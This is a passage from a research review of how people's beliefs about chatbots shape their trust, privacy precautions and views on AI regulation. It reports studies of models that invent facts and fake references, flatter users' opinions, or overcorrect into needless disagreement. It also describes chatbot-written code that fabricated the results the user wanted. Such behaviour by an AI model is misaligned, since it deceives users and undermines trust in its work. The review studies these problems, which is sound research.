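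A more capable model can therefore serve its users worse. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A better model can also do multivariable calculus, but it fails at single-variable calculus, which people learn first. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. The user sees the second model solve a hard calculus problem, assumes that it can do all of mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 200 right and the 100 on single-variable calculus wrong.

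Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models of the time. GPT-4 best matched people's expectations when users would rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong. When users needed to be 99% sure, it came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The difference is small, and the researchers calculated it from a model fitted to their survey rather than by testing new participants. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with current models.

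Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that such errors arise because people expect problems that are hard for people to be hard for AI too. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it did no better on the problems people found easy than on those they found hard. They then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. Predictions for ChatGPT fell as problems became harder for people, though only about half as steeply as predictions for a person. A failure on an easy problem lowered people's expectations more than a failure on a hard one.

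In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices about whether to give a problem to a person or to the AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. But when the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it both kinds, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". This mistake made a fairly small difference to the results. Over ten problems of each kind, using only the AI would produce an average of 13.2 right answers, compared with 14.4 from dividing the work.

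The same habit can make people trust a chatbot too little. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some real failures by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. If someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat and an answer about brands of baby food are both useless, but the second is a stranger mistake for a person to make. Parents who saw strange mistakes lost much more confidence in Dewey than those who saw equally useless but understandable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw strange mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so many of these parents turned down a good source. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, so the effect on behaviour is less certain than the effect on trust.

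People also overestimate how closely a model's choices resemble their own. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user in a series of decisions. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. So believing that a chatbot resembles a person can distort trust even in someone who doesn't think it is conscious.

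People correct these expectations slowly with experience. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 Americans an assistant for three jobs. They scripted its answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. Ten times per job, participants chose whether to use the assistant's answer, saw the correct one, and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

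Participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, requires. Suppose a person expects 70% accuracy and gives that belief as much weight as nine observed answers. After one wrong answer, the formula lowers the estimate by 0.7/10, or 7 percentage points, to 63%. A typical participant would have lowered it only to about 66.5%.

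Beliefs also carried over between jobs. A person who finished one job believing that the assistant was 10 points more accurate began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. The paper treats any carry-over as irrational, which seems too strict. Someone who has just seen an assistant fail at grammar might sensibly expect somewhat less of its travel plans. But in the experiment, the grammar tool's performance was a poor guide to the picture tool's, and people who relied on it would have trusted the picture tool too little.

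### Does believing in a database cause too much trust?

The most popular theory in the Searchlight survey was that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database. Believing this seems likely to lead people to misplace their trust, but the argument for that has several premises, and someone could accept one and reject the next.

The argument works only if people really hold the theory, and as few as 24% of Searchlight's respondents may have held it. They must also think the database is reliable. Someone who imagines something like a bank's records will expect exact answers, but someone who imagines the whole internet may expect a chatbot to repeat the internet's mistakes. The British survey offers the argument some support, because people trusted online search more than chatbots on all six topics. Someone who believes that a chatbot works like a search engine therefore has a reason to trust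 it more.

The most harmful inference is that a chatbot must have a record because it gave an answer. Anyone who expects a chatbot to return nothing when it has no record will trust an opening date it invented for a small-town library.

The theory must then affect what people do when they read an answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident, and in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about the assistant depended partly on how well it had done the previous job. Such cues could easily outweigh a theory people rarely think about. The resulting trust must also be excessive, and it isn't if the product ran a search and summarised the page correctly.

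No published study seems to have both asked people whether chatbots look up their answers and measured whether they accept wrong ones. Rismanchian and colleagues came closest. They found that students who knew more about language models overestimated them less, but they measured expectations, not reliance. The video experiment in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* did measure reliance, and explaining how language models work made no significant difference to how often people followed the chatbot. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) found that students often had incomplete ideas of why chatbots make things up and relied on intuition instead of systematic checks, but because the study is qualitative, it cannot show that the incomplete ideas caused the lack of checking.

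The Searchlight data also cannot show whether mistaken theories lead people to misplace their trust. The gap between users and non-users in defining "hallucinate", 49% against 52%, was within the margin of error. Even a large gap would not establish a cause, because people who choose to use chatbots differ in many other ways from those who do not. Use is also a poor measure of trust, since one person may use a chatbot daily and check everything while another avoids it for lack of interest.

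The database theory therefore plausibly causes some misplaced trust, particularly on obscure subjects, but the evidence doesn't show how much. Experiments that change what people know are a better test.

### What happens when people learn the mechanism

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested this with 36 Estonian students in their final year of school. About half read a short introduction to ChatGPT. The others read a longer text that also explained next-word prediction, the chatbot's limitations and how to use it well. Everyone then tried eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommended answer from GPT-4o. Half of these recommendations were wrong.

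Students who read the longer text said they had learned more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They accepted 49% of the wrong recommendations, against 56% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the right ones, against 19%, a statistically significant difference. Overall, they accepted fewer recommendations, 56% against 68%, mostly because they rejected more of the right ones. They made the correct choice about whether to accept on 57% of puzzles, compared with 62.5% in the other group.

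With so few students, the exact figures are unreliable. The procedure also penalized rejection unusually heavily. When students rejected a recommendation, the researchers removed it from the list of possible answers, so a student who wanted to solve the puzzle independently could no longer choose ChatGPT's answer. Outside the experiment, a person can doubt a right answer, check it and then accept it.

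Still, the result shows how a true theory can lower justified trust in a chatbot. A chatbot produces both its right and wrong answers by predicting the next word, so a student who knows only this has the same reason to doubt every answer. The theory might usefully make someone who trusts a chatbot completely more cautious, but it can't help that person choose which 30 answers out of 100 to check. In the puzzle experiment, students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more right ones, so even careful thought seems to have come with doubt about the recommendations in general.

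Earlier trials had more encouraging results. Puppart and Aru cite one by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both excessive and insufficient reliance on an AI system. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may respond differently to the simulated systems used in such trials than to a chatbot they know.

More practical teaching has also done better. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained how language models work and fail, and had the pupils practise judging and improving answers. Two days later, all 116 pupils used a chatbot for six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested question to ask the chatbot, and half of these suggestions left out information it needed.

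Pupils from the workshop were better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were right. When they used one of the incomplete questions, they asked a follow-up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for other pupils. They also scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3). Their answers to a questionnaire about trust and other attitudes barely changed, and did not predict how well any of the pupils used the chatbot. So teaching can improve how people rely on a chatbot without changing how much they say they trust it.

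The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in scientific ability. The workshop combined theory with practice, and the study can't show which one helped. Given the Estonian result, the practice seems the more likely cause.

Another approach is to teach people which questions are risky. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned Australian ChatGPT users without a university education to see an animation, a set of images or neither. The table shows the average scores of the 592 people included in the analysis.

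| Measure | Animation | Images | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT, out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| Trust in ChatGPT, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Intention to ask riskier health questions, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Intention to ask safer health questions, from 1 to 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Riskier questions included whether to see a doctor about a symptom and what a particular blood test result meant. Safer ones included what a blood test measures. People who saw the material knew more and trusted ChatGPT less, but remained just as willing to ask it safer questions. A general loss of trust would have made them less willing to ask either kind.

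The trial measured what people said they would do, minutes after they had seen the advice, and some may simply have repeated it. It also did not test whether they could spot a wrong answer. Such advice also goes out of date. The researchers wrote their material in 2023 and 2024, and they point out that ChatGPT has since become able to draw on real sources when it answers.

General knowledge of AI does not reliably make people more cautious either. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who rated their AI literacy higher began with higher estimates of the assistant's accuracy. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments in which about 500 people solved logic problems from the American law school admission test, half of them with AI. Most of those using ChatGPT rarely sent more than one prompt per problem, and they overestimated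 how well they had done. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, the people who knew most about AI overestimated their performance the most. They misjudged their own results rather than the chatbot, but this could also lead to misplaced trust, since people who think they have done well have little reason to check the chatbot's answers.

### Warnings and words of doubt

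Warning users is easier than teaching them how chatbots work, and ChatGPT already displays a notice that it can make mistakes. But the notice is the same whether an answer is right or wrong, so it can only change how much people trust the chatbot overall.

General warnings have not worked well in experiments with other AI systems. *Study published: Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau. Participants classified images with advice from an AI system, and the researchers gradually and deliberately lowered the quality of that advice. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. They could at least check the advice by looking at the images, whereas a person who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar law cannot check the answer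 so directly.

People get more useful information when a chatbot expresses doubt about a particular answer. Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people adjusted their confidence accordingly. The phrases did not depend on how likely the answer was to be right, so the researchers selected the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

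A company could design a chatbot to do this, but it would have to base the phrase on a measure that tracks accuracy. Recent tests found that models' stated confidence was too high, which suggests that asking the chatbot how sure it is would not be enough without correction.

Better-calibrated trust did not give people better answers, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose their own answers after reading the model's, and these choices were no more accurate when the phrases matched the model's probability. Most participants lacked the specialist knowledge that the questions required, and although they could recognise a doubtful answer, they generally had no better one. Across these experiments, when they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

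## How do people protect themselves, and does it work?

Chatbot users take precautions to keep information private and to get more reliable answers, and most of these precautions depend on a lay theory. Someone who deletes a chat to protect their privacy assumes that the company's copy is deleted too, and someone who asks "Are you sure?" assumes that the chatbot can go back and check its answer. A precaution can work even if the theory behind it is wrong.

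### Leaving out personal details

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023. Fifteen of them had edited what they typed to protect their privacy. One woman gave a false weight when she asked for a diet and exercise plan, and named a different college when she asked for career advice. Others removed personal details from emails before asking ChatGPT to revise the text, then put the details back. One man pasted in his unpublished paper a few sentences at a time because he feared that ChatGPT might remember all of it.

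Leaving out a detail is the most dependable way to keep it private, because the company never receives it. This works whatever the user believes about chatbots. But the rest of the message can still reveal the detail. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) observed 20 students using Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, in a web browser. One student didn't realise that asking for halal restaurants could reveal their religion until the interviewer asked about privacy. Sending a paper in pieces doesn't hide it from the company either, since all the pieces come from the same account.

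Leaving out personal details can also make the answer worse. One of the people interviewed in 2023 wanted financial advice but wouldn't give his income or mention his children. The advice was so general that he ended the conversation. A tenant who asks about a deposit without mentioning depression will probably get the same answer, but may not hear about help for people who are off sick.

Many people give chatbots personal details anyway. Zhang, Yao and colleagues also read 200 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension. Users gave identifying details about themselves and other people, and some revealed more as ChatGPT asked for more. The researchers chose many of the conversations because they contained personal information, so the sample can't show how common this is. In the interviews for CNTI's *Chatbot Experience*, some people left out medical or financial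 details but took no other precautions, while others freely gave their full names, birth dates and medical documents.

### New chats, deleted chats and opting out

Other precautions limit what happens to information after the user sends it, but under the companies' current rules, each does less than a user might expect.

| Precaution | What a user might expect | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
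| Opening a new chat | The chatbot forgets the old one | Clears the context, but the product may add saved memories or passages from old chats |
| Opening a temporary chat | The company keeps no record | Keeps the chat separate from ordinary ones, but the company stores a copy for 72 hours to 30 days |
| Deleting a chat | Everything in it disappears | Removes the chat from the account, but notes made from it may remain, and the company may keep some copies for years |
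| Opting out of training | The company stops keeping chats | Generally keeps new chats out of training, but the company still stores them |

All four are useful, but people can easily choose the wrong one. Opting out of training, for example, won't stop a chatbot from mentioning a tenant's depression next month. To prevent that, the tenant needs to delete the saved note and, in ChatGPT, the original chat as well.

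In 2023, only five of the 19 people Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed knew that they could opt out of training. When the researchers asked them to look, all but one found the setting, which also switched off chat history. OpenAI offered a form that let people opt out and keep their history, but the link was in a help article and none of the participants found it. OpenAI has since made the training opt-out a separate setting. Six participants, four of them with technical backgrounds, expected to be able to opt out one conversation at a time, like opening a private browser window.

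### What 20 students believed about prompts

Seymour and colleagues asked their students to look up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and to plan a day out. Almost all the students had their own method of writing prompts, and the methods conflicted. Some gave as much detail as possible because they thought a detailed prompt produced a detailed answer. Others used several short prompts because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Others wrote as they would to a person. They had learned these methods from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the companies.

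The opposing theories can both be partly right. A model can use a detail only if it is in the context, but it can overlook one requirement among many. The students had no easy way to tell which problem they had, and often blamed themselves when Copilot gave a poor answer. The prompt is sometimes at fault, but the search may also have found a bad page, or the sampling may have produced an unlucky answer. Rewording the prompt until the answer looks right does not show that the answer is correct.

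Many also believed that the same question would get the same answer later, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed. This follows from the theory that a chatbot looks things up, but it leaves out sampling. People who believe it also have no reason to try the very easy test of asking again in a new chat to see whether the answer changes.

### Telling a chatbot not to flatter

People who think that chatbots flatter their users may tell them to stop. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were given opinions on debatable subjects, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta, and two AI models graded the replies for sycophancy. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the score from 1.13 to 0.51 on the study's statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic. Telling them to turn the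 opinion into a question before answering reduced it to 0.16.

In other experiments, telling models not to be sycophantic failed or went too far. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added hints such as "It is probably not the case" to debate questions. When told not to be sycophantic, Meta's Llama 4 Scout followed the hints more, and Claude Haiku 4.5 became more likely to disagree with the user. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave models cases in which the user was one of the parties. GPT-4.1 normally favoured the user, but became biased against the user when told not to be sycophantic. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, strongly favoured the user whatever the instruction.

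Bhalla and Gligorić had more success when they made models work out what they would say if the user had hinted at the opposite answer. With this method, Llama was only about 1.2 times as likely to say yes when a fairly confident user hinted at yes as when the user hinted at no. But Haiku was less than half as likely to say yes when a very confident user hinted at yes as when the user hinted at no, so the method can cause needless disagreement. The method also needed ten worked examples in the prompt, which few users would write. A user can apply the idea more simply by asking the question in two separate chats, giving opposite opinions, and comparing the answers.

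Telling a chatbot not to flatter the user can do the most harm when the user is right. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three Chinese models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese web searches. The models answered after the user had stated a right or wrong opinion, with and without an instruction not to agree with the user unless the claim was true. The table shows how the instruction changed the answers of two of the models, Qwen with step-by-step reasoning and Doubao without it.

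| Model and user's opinion | Right answers | Wrong answers | "Uncertain" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, user wrong | 56% → 63% | 41% → 34% | 3% → 3% |
| Qwen, user right | 71% → 64% | 26% → 31% | 3% → 4% |
| Doubao, user wrong | 42% → 38% | 22% → 12% | 36% → 50% |
| Doubao, user right | 53% → 43% | 16% → 10% | 32% → 47% |

With the instruction, Qwen was about equally accurate whether the user was right or wrong, so the user's opinion barely affected its answers. That is the instruction's purpose, but it also meant that Qwen no longer benefited from users who were right. On these figures, the instruction raises Qwen's overall accuracy only if users are wrong at least 48% of the time. It may still be worthwhile, because a chatbot's agreement is better evidence that the user is right if the chatbot would have given the same answer without knowing the user's opinion.

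Doubao mostly became less likely to give a definite answer. The instruction also included guidance on when to answer "Uncertain", which may have encouraged that answer. Across all three models, with and without reasoning, the instruction lowered accuracy in all six tests where the user was right and raised it in only two of the six where the user was wrong.

Newer models show a similar trade-off. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested how models respond to suggested answers, half of which were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the prompt attributed the suggestion to a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus was harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Instructions against sycophancy tended to make models less responsive to both users and reliable sources. A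 tenant who tells a chatbot to stop agreeing may therefore also make it less likely to accept an accurate quotation from the lease.

Such instructions can make small models much less accurate. With one instruction, users' wrong suggestions swayed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model 22% of the time instead of 57%, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 57% to 36%.

Asking for criticism has similar limits. With the same instruction, 25% of Llama's comments on maths, arguments and poems were positive, down from 49%. But in personal advice, the share of replies that validated the user rose from 88% to 97%. Harsher comments also aren't necessarily more accurate. Sharma and colleagues found that models criticised the same work more harshly when the user claimed to dislike it, so a chatbot asked for faults may find some whether or not they matter. The tenant would do better to ask which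 clause of the lease contradicts their letter, and then read that clause.

### Asking a neutral question

If the mirror theory is right, hiding one's opinion from a chatbot should make it less sycophantic. In the experiment by Dubois and colleagues, replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, while replies to statements of the same claims scored 24 percentage points higher on sycophancy. Replies were also more sycophantic when the user sounded more certain. Some of the gap between questions and statements may come from the measure, since a question gives the chatbot no opinion to agree with. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell*, a summary for general readers, advises people to ask "Is X true?" instead of writing "I believe X is true". It also notes that the study used single messages on subjects with no clear right answer.

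But there is more than one way to ask a neutral question. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) asked 106 models yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Each model was asked about both options. The table shows how often the models said yes.

| Question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
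| The same question, with both names mentioned | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

All three questions in the first column are neutral, but the models said yes between 31% and 71% of the time. A "no" may mean only that the model declined to choose, so the lowest figure isn't necessarily the most balanced. Users can't assume that a neutral question reveals the model's true opinion. They can compare answers to several wordings, including one that asks about the other option.

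Newer models tended to resist leading questions with "right?", but this may not mean they flatter users less. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking, agreement rose by 24 points on average and in 105 of the 106 models, including those that had resisted "right?".

### "Are you sure?"

Asking a chatbot to check itself can correct a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, measured both effects in four small open models by replying to their multiple-choice answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Qwen3-4B first got 66 of every 100 questions right. After the challenge, it corrected 43% of its wrong answers (about 15) and abandoned 14% of its right ones (about 9), so its score rose to about 72.

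A model that starts with fewer wrong answers has less to gain. If c is the share of wrong answers it corrects and k is the share of right answers it abandons, a challenge helps only when its starting accuracy is below

c / (c + k)

For Qwen3-4B this is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136), or about 76%. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right and changed its answers at the same rates would correct about 4 wrong answers and abandon about 12 right ones. The rates vary by subject. On an easier science test, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers, so the challenge raised its accuracy even from a starting point of 86%.

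The model also needed room to reason, and the gain disappeared when Lee cut its replies off after 96 tokens. Someone who asks "Are you sure?" should therefore let the chatbot explain rather than demand a one-word answer. Even then, a user who gets a different answer can't tell whether the chatbot has corrected a mistake or made one, so the change is mainly a sign that they should check the answer elsewhere.

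### Following citations

Most of the students in Seymour and colleagues' study thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarised its results. They were nearly right, because Copilot based its answers on Bing searches. They also knew that chatbots can make things up. But they trusted factual answers more when they came with citations, and usually felt no need to open the links. One said, "I would not go the extra step".

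Another student did open a link, while looking up the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. The student trusted the link because it seemed to come from part of Britain's National Health Service. It led to a course called Sage and Thyme, which teaches people how to talk to someone in distress. This made the student less sure of Copilot's claims, but the student still thought they were correct because they sounded logical.

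Students who wanted to check something important usually turned to a search engine, which is where they thought Copilot got its answers. A match is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the search can lead to the same mistaken page the chatbot used. Suppose a chatbot that searches the web answers 100 questions. It gets 80 right, misreports a correct page on 10, and accurately repeats a wrong page on the other 10. Someone who opens the same pages will catch the 10 misreported answers but not the 10 taken from wrong pages. Of the 90 answers that match their pages, 80 (89%) are right.

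Now suppose the person consults an unrelated source that is right 90% of the time and, when both it and the chatbot are wrong, gives the same wrong answer only one time in five. It will match 72 of the chatbot's 80 right answers and, on average, fewer than one of the wrong ones, so about 99% of the matching answers are right. It will also disagree with the other 8 right answers, which the person then has to investigate. These numbers are invented, but they show why it helps to check a claim about the law against a government website that the chatbot did not use. Switching from Bing to Google helps little if Google returns the same page.

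### Comparing chatbots

In *["If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is"]*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university about chatbots. All but one used them. Thirty-one said they checked answers outside the chatbot, and 12 said they compared different models. These counts rely on the students' own accounts and don't show how often they did either. Graduate students also probably check more than most people.

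Comparing chatbots is most useful when they disagree, because if the question has a single right answer, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence because companies train their models on much of the same text, and the models may find the same web page. They can also share a bias towards the user, as Parikh's results suggest. If someone tells five chatbots "I've settled on Luna" and all five approve, that person has learned little about whether Luna is a good name.

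### Knowledge, effort and defaults

An accurate theory seems to help people find the right precaution, but not necessarily to use it. Six of the 19 people in the 2023 interviews gave a roughly accurate account of how ChatGPT writes a reply. Four of those six knew they could opt out of training, compared with one of the other 13. All six had technical backgrounds, which may explain why more of them knew about the setting. Three of the four who knew hesitated or refused to use it because they would lose their chat history. Even people with similar theories behaved differently. The man who pasted in his paper a few sentences at a time understood ChatGPT about as well as another participant who willingly shared his unpublished work.

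The students who used Copilot also had a fairly accurate theory but mostly did not open the citations. Checking takes time, and people often use a chatbot to save time. Viana and colleagues found that 22 of their 36 participants had given up using chatbots for some tasks because of the effort involved. One student stopped asking them to find research papers because sorting out the invented ones took as long as an ordinary search. This protected the student from false references without requiring a theory of why chatbots invent them.

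Another student accepted a chatbot's code without noticing anything wrong, then changed the input data and saw that the graph stayed the same. The code contained a function that generated the results the student wanted to see.

Default settings matter most for people who don't know they have a choice. In June 2026, according to DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, 53% of 1,944 American adults did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and 58% were uncomfortable with the practice. DuckDuckGo offers a private chat service, so it benefits from such worries, and it did not weight the results. If the figures are right, and people who know about the practice are as likely to object as those who don't, then 58 out of 100 people would object, but only about 27 of them would know there was anything to opt out of. Even if all 27 opted out, the other 31 would still have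 their chats used for training if they used such a chatbot. A default that kept chats out of training would protect those 31 even if they never learned about the practice.

Companies could also make answers easier to check. Seymour and colleagues suggest a button that opens the user's question in a search engine. More people would probably check if it took one click, but the search might return the same pages the chatbot used.

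## Do lay theories explain what people want from the law?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but their beliefs about how chatbots work do not seem to be the main reason. One such regulation could require companies to keep chats out of training by default.

### What people ask for

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two nationally representative surveys on whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Between 17 February and 20 March 2026, 65% of 1,330 American adults answered "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". Between 16 June and 19 July, 68% of 1,320 adults answered "too little", an increase that could be due to chance.

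This question measures dissatisfaction with the government's record, not support for any particular rule. A person worried about data centres, a parent worried about flattering chatbots, and someone who has no idea what the government has done could all answer "too little".

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 American adults conducted from 5 July to 1 August 2026. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. Strict regulation because of AI's potential risks was favoured by 59%, while 25% favoured minimal regulation to promote innovation. About three-quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when they use AI to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any of these requirements. These demands concern what organisations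 do with AI, and people can make them without having a theory of why chatbots behave as they do.

Many Americans want more regulation from a government they do not expect to regulate well. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, the Pew Research Center found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. If Pew and Annenberg describe the same public, at least 32% of Americans hold both Pew's 67% view and Annenberg's 65% view that the government has done too little (67 + 65 − 100). The two views are consistent, since a government's inaction is a reason to doubt it.

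Heavy users differ from others more clearly on whom to trust about AI regulation. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 34% of Americans would trust their member of Congress over an AI company's chief executive, 26% would trust the executive, and 40% were not sure. Among daily users, 44% would trust the executive and 34% their member of Congress.

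### Do people who know more want different rules?

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found that people who knew more about AI were more likely to want it regulated, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance produced the demand for regulation. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India, how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. People who answered three knowledge questions correctly scored 0.26 points higher on the seven-point scale than people who did not, after adjustment for age, education, income and several attitudes.

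The knowledge questions had little to do with lay theories, however. People had to identify an AI application (unlocking a phone by face recognition), a company that develops AI (Anthropic) and a feared consequence of AI (convincing fake videos). A person could answer all three correctly and still believe that ChatGPT looks everything up in a database. Having heard about the danger of fake videos helps people answer the last question, and may also make them want regulation. Careless respondents may explain part of the link too, because someone who clicks at random will tend to fail the questions and give a middling answer about regulation.

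Rutgers tested knowledge more thoroughly, giving people 12 statements to judge as accurate or inaccurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose one or the other. Daily users averaged 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. The published summary does not compare these scores with people's views on regulation.

No published study seems to have asked people how chatbots work and then compared their answers with their support for particular rules. The Searchlight survey asked about both subjects and its data are public, so someone could check whether people who chose the database explanation want different laws. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University have also published a poll online with a tool for breaking down the results. The poll, described in appleslicemusic's post *We polled 2,122 Americans on AI and regulation,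 and built a visualizer*, covers specific regulations, trust, and how people expect AI to affect power, inequality and the meaning of work. Such expectations about AI's consequences seem to matter more than beliefs about its mechanism.

### Expected harm, party and trust

*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's release about its spring survey, compares views on regulation with what people expected AI to do to the country over ten years. The table shows those results alongside the differences by party and AI use.

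| Group, February–March 2026 | Said the government had done too little |
| --- | --- |
| Expected AI's impact to be very negative | 83% |
| Expected AI's impact to be very positive | 43% |
| Democrats | 77% |
| Republicans | 53% |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 67% |
| Had used it up to a few times | 70% |
| Had used it many times or almost every day | 60% |

Expectations made the largest difference, but the 43% is imprecise because only about 7% of the sample expected a very positive impact. Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar pattern. People who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who saw it as an opportunity, more than twice the difference associated with knowledge. High education and high income were about as strongly associated with support as perceived risk was.

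People also chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in warfare. They chose proposals meant to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals meant to promote innovation. They chose government rules only about three points more often than rules written by technology firms. People preferred safety more strongly if they thought AI's consequences for society were unpredictable. This belief comes closest to a theory of how AI behaves, but it concerns AI's effects on society, and a person could hold it while thinking that chatbots follow a fixed script.

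The seven-point gap between non-users and heavy users in the Annenberg survey could be due to chance. Lay theories could still affect what people want from the law, even though novices and regular users want much the same thing. Searchlight and Rutgers both found that regular users understand the mechanism no better than other people do, so comparing them with novices does not compare accurate theories with mistaken ones. A mistaken theory that nearly everyone held could raise the demand for regulation in every group without producing a gap between them.

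An experiment that changed people's beliefs could detect such an effect. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to take tasks from a human manager or an algorithm, according to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, while factual information about the technology changed those views significantly. So what people know can affect what they want from policy. The study did not concern chatbots, and nobody seems to have tested whether explaining next-word prediction changes people's views on chatbot laws.

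Party matters more in some surveys than in others. Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on Annenberg's question, which prompts people to judge the current government, but only five points apart (62% and 57%) when Rutgers asked whether they wanted strict regulation. Between late 2024 and August 2026, confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Most people in both parties now want strict regulation despite this difference in confidence.

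The evidence on trust is conflicting. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults about slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems. People who saw more risk or trusted the government more were more likely to support these measures, and people who trusted AI companies were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant effect of trust in government or in AI companies. They asked about something much milder than a ban, and people may need to trust a government more before they will let it prohibit something.

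*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. It found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The link with adequacy explains little, because someone who calls the rules too strict has already partly answered whether there should be rules.

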